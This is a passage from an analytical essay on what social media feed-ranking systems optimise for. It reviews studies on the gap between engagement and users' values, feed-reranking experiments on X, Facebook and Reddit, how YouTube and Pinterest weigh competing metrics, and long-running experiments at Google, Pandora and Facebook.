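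One study compared each user's ranking of values with the ranking of those values in different sets of posts. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and −1 means the order is reversed. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30. The values that X promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
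|---|---|---|
| Values X promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the user likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the user reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replies to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but they sometimes reply to argue. X's 2023 formula gave replies far more weight than likes. If Democrats often replied to posts they objected to, the ranking system could learn to show them more such posts, which would then draw more replies.

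The evidence for the mismatch is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. A second study again found that X promoted values at odds with those of Democrats (a correlation of −0.20), though the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. The evidence for the explanation is more limited because replies made up only 6.8% of recorded reactions. If that share applies to the 961 reactions with labelled values, the analysis uses only about 65 replies. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested the mechanism causally. Stanford HAI describes users as more likely to engage with posts they disagree with, but the results for likes and reposts show the opposite.

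Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported the explanation, saying that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said that X had since greatly increased the weight on replies to friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data for the reduction, but he had little reason to invent the original problem.

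A mismatch of values also doesn't prove that people dislike what they see. Someone who cares deeply about tolerance may want to read about intolerance. Milli and colleagues asked people directly whether they wanted each tweet, and the results were less damning.

### When stated preferences mislead

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than survey answers, because people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear, or describe the person they would like to be. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) give an example in *Recommendation and Temptation*. One of them joined Netflix when it still sent DVDs by post, ordered the nearly four-hour film "Lawrence of Arabia", returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight. The request was sincere, but a service that filled a feed with such films would lose its audience to something easier to watch.

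In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a service bases its recommendations on these aspirations. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read certain news articles and how much they would ideally want to, then trained one model on each set of answers. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts, and most then received a recommendation from one of the two models. The comparison below covers the 2,504 people for whom the models disagreed.

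| Outcome | "Actual" preference | "Ideal" preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | **52%** | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1–7) | **4.02** | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | **3.91** |
| Felt their time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | **4.26** |
| Likely to use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | **3.48** |

Participants would also have paid 19% more for the service that catered to their ideals. A company that judged the two models by clicks would choose the one its customers valued less. But both models did better than random recommendations on every measure, so what people feel drawn to is still a useful guide to what they want.

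The experiment doesn't settle which articles were better for people. Participants enjoyed the ideal articles less, and someone who has just read about personal finance instead of a paternity scandal may feel obliged to say it was good for her. Participants also read only one article each, and they said whether they would return but didn't have to do so.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences a user holds on reflection as the user's real ones. This seems reasonable for someone who regrets staying up until three in the morning, but less convincing for someone who enjoys celebrity gossip and feels she ought to prefer foreign policy.

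Companies have few survey answers, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using these answers to check what kind of content a platform has rather than to rank posts. A few thousand answers might show that satisfaction rises with the length of a visit up to 20 minutes and then falls. This would suggest that the content is valuable but also moreish, and engineers would know to stop treating longer visits as better.

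### Whether retention corrects the error

Defenders of engagement can reply that a company will eventually notice its mistake, because dissatisfied people leave. Facebook's two-year experiment with clickbait supports this argument. In the Kleinberg model, however, the user in the first table keeps visiting when p is 0.9, although she gains only a tenth as much as she did at the start. Retention therefore protects her only from a feed that is worse than nothing.

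The company gets an earlier warning if some users have better alternatives. Suppose the value of people's alternatives, W, is spread evenly between 0 and 3. When p is 0, everyone visits and views an average of five items. When p is 0.9, only 36% visit, and they view an average of 14 items each. The average visit is almost three times as long but total viewing has hardly changed, so the company can see the problem only in the number of visitors.

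*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, 2024) gives a more hopeful theoretical result. Ranking by engagement can make users much worse off, but a sufficiently patient platform can achieve nearly the best possible results for both engagement and users' welfare, without measuring welfare. It places a few risky items, which a user may love or ignore, among popular ones. The popular items maintain engagement while the user discovers things she values more. The platform must give the distant future almost as much weight as today, which a launch test of one or two weeks doesn't do.

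Retention also misleads when people return for fear of missing out, as some of the students on TikTok did.

### Inferring preferences on reflection

In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta propose inferring what people value from when they return to a platform. They assume that an item that only gratifies an impulse makes a return more likely for a short time, while a useful one has a lasting effect. Suppose a celebrity teaser initially raises a user's rate of visits by 0.4 a day, and this effect halves every day. A guide to mending a tap raises the rate by only 0.1 a day, but the effect halves every 30 days. After about two days the guide has the larger effect, which lasts for weeks. The researchers tested their method on synthetic data, which can show that it recovers the two effects if people behave as assumed, but not whether people actually behave that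 way.

Anwar and colleagues describe an earlier method by Milli that uses deliberate signals, such as clicks on a "show me less of this" button, to help engineers interpret more common ones. If people press the button on 1% of the posts they linger over but only 0.1% of those they share, lingering is a poorer sign of value than sharing.

Anwar and colleagues' own method compares ratings with choices. They assume that both reflect an item's lasting value and its immediate temptation, but that ratings depend more on lasting value because people think before giving them. Once a system has estimated the two, it recommends the item with the highest

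expected value = P(she chooses it) × its value + P(she doesn't) × value of her alternative

The best recommendation therefore depends on what else she might do.

| Invented video | Value | Chance she chooses it | Expected value if she would otherwise scroll elsewhere (worth 2) | Expected value if she would otherwise study (worth 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour biography | 9 | 10% | 2.7 | **8.1** |
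| Popular science show | 6 | 60% | **4.4** | 6.8 |
| Cat video | 3 | 90% | 2.9 | 3.5 |

If she would otherwise scroll through another app, the science show is the best recommendation. If she has an exam to prepare for, the biography is better, mainly because she will probably ignore it and go back to work. A company that earns money from her attention has an obvious reason not to choose recommendations this way.

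In their simulations, the method produced more lasting value than ranking by clicks or by ratings. Where the platform's items were better for users than the alternatives, ranking by clicks also did better than ranking by ratings, because people ignored the worthy items that ranking by ratings showed them and left for something worse. The researchers then used 32 million real people's film ratings from the website MovieLens. The data did not include which films the site had recommended or which ones people had passed over, so the researchers simulated both. They also judged each method on choices generated by their fitted model, so the test does not show whether real viewers would be better off.

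People can also describe the feed they want in words. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to turn such descriptions into feeds on the social network Bluesky. In a study lasting several weeks, 15 users discovered new material and filtered out unwanted posts, but some found the work tiring. The users' comments favoured combining such feeds with engagement ranking. People who volunteer to design a feed are probably more willing than most to make the effort.

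Interruptions require less effort from users. In the Kleinberg model, a prompt to take a break gives the reflective self a chance to decide. Someone who is still interested carries on, while someone who has stayed on impulse leaves. A platform could also ask people how much they had meant to view. If they wanted five items and viewed nine, the extra four imply that p, the probability that an item keeps them viewing on impulse, is 0.8.

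Meta's settlement with the states will create many such interruptions for teenagers. If most of them leave when the prompt appears after short videos but continue when it appears after messages from friends, time spent on the videos is a worse guide to what they want than time spent on the messages.

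## What happens when the feed is changed

A prompt to take a break doesn't change the feed itself, but researchers have also changed what people see in their feeds and recorded what they did next. Milli and colleagues instead asked people to rate tweets from two rankings. Changing feeds in this way tests what a platform is optimising for without relying on leaked documents or published code. If engineers have tuned a feed to maximise some quantity, most changes by outsiders should reduce it.

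### How a change can rule out an objective

Suppose the political quarrel is at the top of the invented feed from the first section. A researcher who replaces it with the guide to mending a tap lowers the chance of a click from 15% to 6%, expected viewing from 0.9 minutes to 0.6, the chance of a reply from 9% to 3%, and revenue from 0.2 cents to 0.1. All four would fall if the feed were maximising any one of them, so the result doesn't show which one the engineers wanted to increase. If the researcher uses the concert recording instead, expected viewing rises to 2.4 minutes and revenue to 0.6 cents, so the original feed wasn't maximising either.

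The size and direction of the change also matter. Let x be some setting of the feed, such as the share of hostile posts, and let x* be the setting that produces the most of a quantity Q. Near that peak,

Q(x) ≈ Q(x*) − k(x − x*)²

where k measures how sharply Q falls away. If moving the setting by a certain amount costs 4% of viewing time, moving it half as far costs only 1%. A mild change may therefore have no detectable effect even if the company pursues nothing but viewing time. At the peak, however, moving the setting in either direction reduces Q. If Q rises in one direction and falls in the other, the engineers have tuned the feed for something else, or haven't tuned it very well.

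### Switching the ranking off

The simplest change is to show posts in chronological order. Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, did this for Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 American election. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the chronological feeds lowered engagement and substantially changed the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

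A fall in engagement after a feed's ranking is removed fits almost every theory of what platforms optimise for. A feed ranked for attention or advertising revenue should lose engagement, and so should one ranked for users' welfare, because people tend to spend less time on a feed they like less.

Gauthier and colleagues were able to run a similar experiment without X's help because in 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. They paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Among the 24% who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Among the rest, who had been using the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one lowered the index by 0.06, which could be due to chance. The index is based on users' own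 reports of how they used X, so it may miss small changes in viewing time.

Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. This suggests that X ranked for engagement, although the comparison is partly circular, since a post that X promotes reaches more people who can like it. The ranked feed also had a higher share of conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%) and an only slightly higher share of liberal ones. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk bought the company, so his politics may not explain the difference.

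Switching the ranking on moved people's opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off for people who had been using it did not move their opinions back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing in the chronological feed. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the study, and may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, a chronological feed still reflects years of earlier ranking, and experiments that turn the ranking off underestimate its effects.

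### Moving hostile posts up and down

A narrower change can show the effect of one kind of post. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) points out that experiments on real platforms usually require the company's cooperation, which is rare. Browser extensions let researchers run them without it. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to the method, explains that an extension can intercept the posts a website sends and reorder or edit them before the user sees them.

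In an earlier field experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as causal evidence that toxic content attracts more engagement.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile political posts in the feeds of 1,256 American X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes how a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The flagged posts made up about 11% of the average feed.

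After three days without changes, the researchers ran two week-long experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added flagged posts that agreed with the user's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also rose and fell with exposure, but only while people were using the feed.

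Because the researchers changed the feed in both directions, their results can also be used to look for a peak.

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts liked | 4.96% → 4.15% | 4.48% → 5.46% |
| Share of posts reshared | 0.74% → 0.46% | 0.52% → 1.07% |
| Sessions per day | 1.53 → 1.49 | 1.65 → 1.53 |

The first figure in each pair is for the control group. Likes and reshares fell when the extension demoted hostile posts and rose when it added them, which suggests that X was showing fewer such posts than would have maximised those actions. Sessions fell in both experiments, as they would if X had tuned its feed for return visits. But none of these differences was statistically significant, so they illustrate how the test works but don't establish what X was optimising for.

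The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version of the study, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. The earlier version found no significant effect on either. The effect is small in both versions, so X could probably have made its feed less hostile without losing much engagement.

### Five rankings on three platforms

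The largest independent experiment of this kind is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to propose rankings that might reduce political hostility, then tested three of the proposals and two rankings of their own. Their browser extension changed the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American users from September 2024 to February 2025. The final sample of 9,386 people included a control group whose feeds passed through the same server with the same delay but kept their original order.

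Two of the rankings only reordered what the platform supplied. One put constructive posts and comments first, using software to look for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The other did the same, but also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage. A third ranking replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that contradicted party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. Another replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value. The last added stories from 95 reliable news outlets, limited to 15% of the feed.

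The table shows how each ranking changed minutes of use per day, political polarisation and reported experience, compared with the control group. The last two columns are in standard deviations, and bold marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Facebook | X | Reddit | Polarisation | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts first | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.015 | −0.025 |
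| Constructive first, toxic last | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** | **−0.042** | −0.016 |
| Challenging stereotypes | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 | −0.020 | **−0.064** |
| Approval from both parties | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Added news | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 | **−0.044** | **−0.068** |

In Stray and colleagues' main results, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. People in the study used these sites on their computers for an average of only about 5.5, 1.8 and 3 minutes a day respectively, so the changes were roughly −7%, −11% and +11%.

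These headline times almost exactly match the combined result for the first two rankings, although the paper presents them as an average across all five. This is probably because the statistical model compares people who share a start date, and the researchers gave the control group the same start date as the first two rankings, while the other three began about a month later. A simple average of the five rows gives a rise on X of only 0.13 minutes.

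Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. People felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, and the gap between the two ratings narrowed by about 1.5 degrees from an average of 40. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

Reported experience got worse by 0.038 standard deviations. This index covers whether people had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, been upset or seen something they thought bad for the world. The ranking that challenged stereotypes increased time on X but made reported experience worse. This is another reason to doubt Zuckerberg's argument that time spent is a proxy for value, although the index combines all three platforms, not just X.

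### Why people may have spent longer on X

Four of the five rankings reduced viewing time on Facebook, which is what we would expect if the company tunes its feed for viewing time. On X, four of the five appeared to increase it, two of them significantly. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform has already reached the point where it can benefit society further only by losing business.

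If the increase is real, X's usual ranking was not maximising these users' viewing time. That would fit X's 2023 formula, which weighted replies heavily. The total number of likes, shares and other actions on X also rose, by about 0.4 a day from an average of 2, but the published totals don't separate likes from replies. With the 2023 weights, ten extra likes would add 5 points and one lost reply would subtract 13.5, so the experiment can't show whether the new rankings did better or worse by X's formula.

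X may also have been maximising viewing time over a shorter period, or on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge saw the new rankings for several months, far longer than the usual launch test, and short-run and long-run effects can differ, as they did in Facebook's clickbait experiment.

Another possibility is that the order of posts matters less on X than its engineers suppose. The first two rankings moved each post by about 15 places in a list of 50. If a list of n posts is shuffled at random,

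average move = (n² − 1) / 3n

which is 16.7 places when n is 50. The new rankings therefore disturbed X's order almost as much as a random shuffle would have, yet people did not spend less time there. X had still selected the 50 posts for each user, so the result says little about how well it makes that selection.

Other explanations have nothing to do with X's objective. The extension changed all three feeds at once, so people may have moved to X because Facebook and Reddit had become less absorbing. However, participants who used X for five minutes a week or less spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but no more on X. This counts against that explanation, although people who rarely use X may be unlikely to turn to it.

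Chance is harder to rule out. Before the experiment, people in the five treatment groups spent an average of 5.6 minutes a day on X, compared with 6.5 in the control group. The study measures how each group changed from its starting point. If part of that gap was due to chance and temporary, it would have closed even without the new rankings, and the analysis would have counted this as a rise. The Facebook results fit this explanation, because the treatment groups started about a minute higher than the control group and then fell, but the Reddit results don't, because the treatment groups started slightly lower and fell further.

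A few heavy users could also strongly affect the average, because the typical participant spent only seconds a day on X. The experiment is therefore suggestive evidence that X wasn't maximising viewing time, but it is too weak to identify what X was maximising instead. A test that changed only X's feed, with many more heavy users and separate counts of replies, would be more informative.

### One user at a time

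All the extension experiments are limited to browsers. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, and could not change what those people saw on their phones. A new ranking that reduces hostility would probably have a larger effect if it also applied to the phone app. But people who mostly use phones may respond differently, and fewer than 4% of those who began the screening survey ended up in the sample.

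The experiments also change only a few thousand people's feeds. A participant's friends still share the posts that the usual ranking shows them, and creators have no reason to write differently. If X put constructive posts first for everyone, politicians and journalists might write more of them, which would add to the benefit. They might also learn to imitate whatever the software scores highly. Stray and colleagues dropped a measure of nuance from their rankings because it mostly detected long comments. On a platform that used it, people could have reached more readers by padding their posts.

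These limits also affect what experiments can show about a company's objectives. A company might accept less viewing time today to attract better creators, and an experiment on individual users would not measure the later benefit. Companies can test for such effects by changing the feed for a whole country or community, which outsiders can't do.

### Instagram without its ranking

Companies have tested chronological feeds themselves and sometimes describe the results. In September 2026, as Australia considered a law on feed ranking, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told reporters there that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when people switch to a chronological feed. He said satisfaction also drops sharply, because companies, brands and publishers fill the feed (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*).

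The fall in satisfaction matters more to this debate than the fall in engagement. Constantin points out that Australian legislators regard high engagement and long viewing times as the harm, so they might welcome less of both. But if people are much less satisfied without the ranking, then the ranking gives them something they value on reflection, which strengthens Meta's argument that it serves its users.

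Constantin also argues that brands post so often because Instagram's ranking rewarded them for it. An experiment on individual users can't show whether brands would post less if everyone had a chronological feed. They might post more, since each new post would go to the top. Instagram could prevent this by limiting how many posts from each account appear in a feed, so a test of a purely chronological feed doesn't establish that people need the current ranking.

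"As much as 50%" could describe an average or an extreme case. If a tenth of users lost half their engagement and the rest lost 10%, the average fall would be only 14%, assuming everyone started at the same level. To check Mosseri's statement, outsiders would need to know how Instagram chose the people in its test, how long the test lasted and whether "engagement" meant minutes, likes or something else. They would also need the wording of the satisfaction question, the share of people who answered it and the weekly results, because a sharp drop in the first week might fade as people unfollowed brands they didn't want to see.

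Meta could release such data without revealing anyone's posts. Piccardi and colleagues published engagement data from their experiment and their analysis code in the public files for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

Meta's settlement with the states could produce a better test, because the company must keep asking teenagers whether they want a chronological feed. Those who say yes will differ from those who say no, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. But Meta could randomly vary the wording of the question. Suppose one version leads 30% of teenagers to switch and another leads 10%, and the first group then averages 39 minutes a day while the second averages 40. If the wording affects viewing only by causing people to switch, then

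effect on those who switch = (39 − 40) / (0.30 − 0.10) = −5 minutes a day

The same calculation with satisfaction scores would show whether teenagers who switched because of the wording liked their feeds less.

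## How objectives are combined and how the mix changes over time

A change to a feed usually improves some measures and worsens others. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the ranking that challenged stereotypes increased time on X but worsened the experience people reported. A company with several goals therefore has to decide how much of one to give up for another. It can weight the goals in a formula, or maximise one and set limits on the rest.

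### Weights as exchange rates, limits as prices

In the invented feed from the first section, the concert recording offers 2.4 expected minutes and a rating of 3.8, and the guide to mending a tap offers 0.6 minutes and a rating of 4.6. The recording beats the other three items on both measures, so only it and the guide are worth considering. Economists call such a set of options the Pareto frontier: nobody can improve on one measure without losing some of the other. Suppose the feed ranks items by

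score = minutes + w × rating

The recording and the guide tie when w is (2.4 − 0.6) / (4.6 − 3.8) = 2.25. A company that sets w at 2.25 treats one rating point as worth 2.25 minutes of viewing. Raising w past 2.25 moves the guide ahead of the recording.

Now suppose managers set no weight, but require the item in the top place to have an average rating of at least 4.2 over many visits. If the guide takes the top place in a share x of visits, then

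average minutes = 2.4 − 1.8x

average rating = 3.8 + 0.8x

Within the limit, the feed can get at most 1.5 minutes, with x at one half. If managers raise the limit by a tenth of a point, to 4.3, x rises to 0.625 and minutes fall by 0.225 to 1.275. The loss is again 2.25 minutes per point, a rate economists call the shadow price of the limit. A limit of 3.7 would have a shadow price of zero, because the recording meets it anyway.

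The two methods give different results when the feed changes. Suppose a new batch of videos is longer but worse. A fixed weight still trades watch time against ratings at the same rate, so the average rating falls. With a limit, the average rating stays the same, but the platform gives up more watch time for each point of rating.

### How YouTube moved from weights to limits

YouTube has used both methods. Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, described a system that predicted engagement, such as clicks and time watched, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. The 2019 paper explains that YouTube combined the predictions by "weighted multiplication", with weights that engineers tuned by hand. A common form is

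score = engagement^a × satisfaction^b

Here the weights determine how large a percentage rise in one prediction offsets a given percentage fall in the other. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, a 2% rise in predicted satisfaction offsets about a 1% fall in predicted engagement. A video with no predicted satisfaction scores zero however long people would watch it, whereas a weighted sum would still give it credit for predicted engagement.

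With hand-tuned weights, engineers could shift the balance between goals by accident when they changed something else. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024) report in *Learned Ranking Function* that one change to the design of YouTube's model moved a secondary metric by 13.15%. YouTube then switched to maximising one main objective, a measure of viewers' long-term satisfaction with what they watch, while keeping the others above set levels. After the switch, the same change moved the secondary metric by only 1.46%.

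Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, automated the search for weights that meet these limits. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube shows viewers videos picked at random from the candidates, which gives it evidence that its own ranking hasn't shaped. The software tries many sets of weights on random pairs of videos, works out which video each set would have put first, and averages the secondary metric over the winners. It then solves

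minimise w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ², with each secondary metric at or above its floor

The smallest weights that meet the required minimums change the main ranking least. YouTube repeats the search for these weights regularly, for example every day. When engineers deliberately used a model known to lower one secondary metric, that metric fell by 13.4% with a fixed weight and by just over 2% with an automatically chosen one.

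If a metric already meets its floor, the software sets its weight to zero, but the company would restore the weight the next day if the metric fell below the floor. A zero therefore doesn't mean that YouTube doesn't care about the metric. For a system of this kind, outsiders would learn little about the company's priorities from a list of weights like the one X published. They would learn much more from the floors, which Chang and colleagues don't disclose. The paper describes one of the two metrics in its tests only as a property of the video, and the other as governing how YouTube ranks different formats.

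Wu and colleagues also found that one part of a platform can gain at the expense of the whole. Their system estimates what a viewer will do if she ignores the suggestions beside a video, since she may find something good on the home page instead. When they removed that estimate, the satisfaction credited to the suggestions rose by 0.2% but YouTube's overall measure fell by 0.46%, so a team judged only on the suggestions would have released the worse version.

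### Letting managers choose a point on the frontier

Pinterest, where people save images called Pins, lets its managers choose between trade-offs. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, explain that managers used to choose weights after weeks or months of tests, without seeing which trade-offs were possible. The new software applies random weights to up to 1.25% of requests to learn how each of 49 pairs of weights affects two outcomes, saves and views of related Pins. A single dial then sets how much each outcome counts. The live results below compare three dial settings with the old fixed weights.

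| Setting | Saves | Related-Pin views | Sessions with a key positive action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours saves | **+2.26%** | −0.21% | −0.09% |
| Balanced | +1.35% | −0.04% | −0.02% |
| Favours related Pins | +0.66% | **+0.30%** | **+0.13%** |

Moving from the top row to the bottom one lowers saves by 1.60 points and raises related-Pin views by 0.51 points. A manager who cares only about these two outcomes and chooses the bottom row must think that 1% more views is worth at least 3.1% more saves. On these figures, one of the other two settings does better than the balanced one at any fixed rate of trading saves for views, though the gaps are small enough that chance could have played a part.

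The software can also choose different weights for each request. On average it raised the weight on related-Pin views from 9.1 to 11.83. When engineers gave everyone the weight of 11.83, saves fell by 0.24%, whereas the personalised weights raised them by 0.12%. Pinterest therefore gains by using different weights for different people and occasions, so no single number describes its objective. The software still considers only the current request, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for whether people come back.

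A limit can also serve a purpose that users never see. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a test on about a million listeners, in which a streaming service maximised listening while aiming for a set share of plays for "a designated content subset". Software of this type raises the bonus for the favoured tracks when their share is too low and cuts it when the share is high enough. In the test, this method increased their share by 5.44%, compared with 3.60% for a fixed weighted average, without reducing minutes played. The mathematics would be the same whether the favoured tracks were by new artists or cost the service less.

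Other companies are removing the visible formula. Li, Wang and Gai (2025) describe a system for the Chinese short-video service Kuaishou that learns how to combine predictions instead of using a formula written by engineers. They note that no single signal fully captures satisfaction, so someone still has to decide what the system should learn from.

### Three experiments that lasted long enough

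All these methods depend on measures that software can record quickly, but people take months to respond to some changes. Three companies have published experiments that ran long enough to measure these delayed responses.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied whether people using Google Search learn to ignore advertisements. They gave one group a different number or quality of advertisements for about three months, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned. To follow the learning as it happened, they also compared people who had seen the new advertisements throughout with people who saw them for only a day. Willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve close to

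change after t months = L × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where L is the final change and τ sets how fast people learn. Suppose extra advertisements raise revenue by 8% at once, L is −10% and τ is two months. After two weeks people click 2.2% less, and revenue is still up by 5.6%. After a year they click 10% less, and revenue is down by 2.8%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is the one that led Google to act. In 2011 it changed its auction to give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking, and it later cut the number of advertisements on phones by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business.

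The music service Pandora ran a larger test from June 2014 to April 2016. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares nine groups among almost 35 million listeners, with group averages ranging from 2.7 to 5.0 advertisements an hour. At first, 10% more advertisements cut listening by about 0.2%. The effect grew for more than a year and levelled off at 0.7%. Most of the loss came from people listening on fewer days or giving up Pandora, and only 18% came from shorter listening on the days they used it.

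The long-run effect was still small. If listening falls by 0.7% when advertisements rise by 10%, people hear about 9% more advertisements in total. Pandora's test shows that a short experiment can badly underestimate a loss even when it gets the direction right. More advertisements also led some people to pay for the ad-free version. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* analyses a later Pandora experiment in which subscriptions settled in under six months but listening took over a year. A company that stopped after six months would therefore count all of the gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening.

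In Facebook's test, the company sent some users only a few notifications, and they began to use Facebook less. The data scientists suspected that happier users would eventually use the app more, so they kept the test running for a year, according to their post reproduced under the title *Analytics at Meta* (2023). By the end, the users who got few notifications were using Facebook more than those who got the usual ones.

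| Experiment | Length | Early effect | Later effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, search advertisements | About 3 months per study | More advertisements can look profitable | People learn to ignore poor ones | New auction rule; about 50% fewer on phones |
| Pandora, audio advertisements | 21 months | 10% more cuts listening by 0.2% | 0.7% | Not disclosed, under an agreement with Pandora |
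| Facebook, fewer notifications | 1 year | Use falls | Use rises above the comparison group | Kept the test running despite the early fall |

Facebook's willingness to wait is weaker evidence of concern for users than it may seem, because the team expected usage to recover. It did, so the company never had to choose between user satisfaction and usage, and Google's cut likewise paid for itself.

A better prediction target can avoid part of the problem. Meta (2022) describes how Instagram began choosing notifications by how much they raised the chance that someone would open the app, instead of by how likely the person was to click. A notification that raises the chance from 58% to 60% adds only two percentage points, while one that raises it from 5% to 20% adds 15, even though fewer people respond to it. After the change, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline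 in engagement. Facebook's system now predicts both whether a person will open the app and whether she wants the notification, according to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*. The weight given to each prediction would matter most for unwanted notifications that still get people to open the app.

### Predicting six months from one week

Few companies can wait a year for each decision. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, each of which may run more than 10,000 tests a year. The platforms' standard problem is to use what people do in the first week to predict how a new ranking will affect the number of daily users in six months.

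The simplest stand-in is the same measure taken early and multiplied by a conversion factor. Workshop participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it follows a curve like the one Google found, then

share of the final effect after t days = 1 − 2^(−t/30)

This gives 15% after a week and 28% after two. Engineers would multiply a one-week result by nearly seven, which would also multiply any random error in it.

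A more elaborate stand-in, the surrogate index, combines several early measures. Engineers fit a model to old records to predict from those measures who will still be using the service months later, then apply it to both groups in a new test. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes a streaming service that wants to improve 90-day retention and adds users to its test over 12 weeks. Four months after the test starts, the service has 90-day outcomes for only a third of them but first-week viewing data for everyone.

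*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind the index. Given the early measures, the long-term outcome must be independent of the change being tested. The relation between early and late behaviour must also be the same in the test as in the old records.

Notifications can break the first assumption. Suppose that, in the old records, people who made one more visit in their first week were four percentage points more likely to stay for 90 days. If extra notifications add half a visit, the index predicts a gain of two points. But the notifications also annoy people, which the visit count doesn't capture, so retention might fall by one point. The four-point difference may also be partly due to free time, because people with more of it both visit more and stay longer. At Pandora, methods based on ordinary records often gave biased estimates of the effect of advertisements,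 and some estimates had the wrong sign.

Sigerson and colleagues report that reversals are rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. That is reassuring for most changes, but two months is short compared with Pandora's year. The reversals cluster in changes to content quality, aggressive attempts to earn money from games, and pricing, where a company's short-run gain is most likely to come at users' expense. For example, YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos had cut watch time by 0.5% after three weeks and only later began to help, so a standard test would have counted against it.

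A proxy measure also has to convince managers, who want to know why it changed. The workshop participants therefore preferred simple measures, and concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. The nine-year test of Facebook advertisements by Brynjolfsson and colleagues was one such experiment, and it used a holdback group that the company already kept.

### Doctorow's three stages

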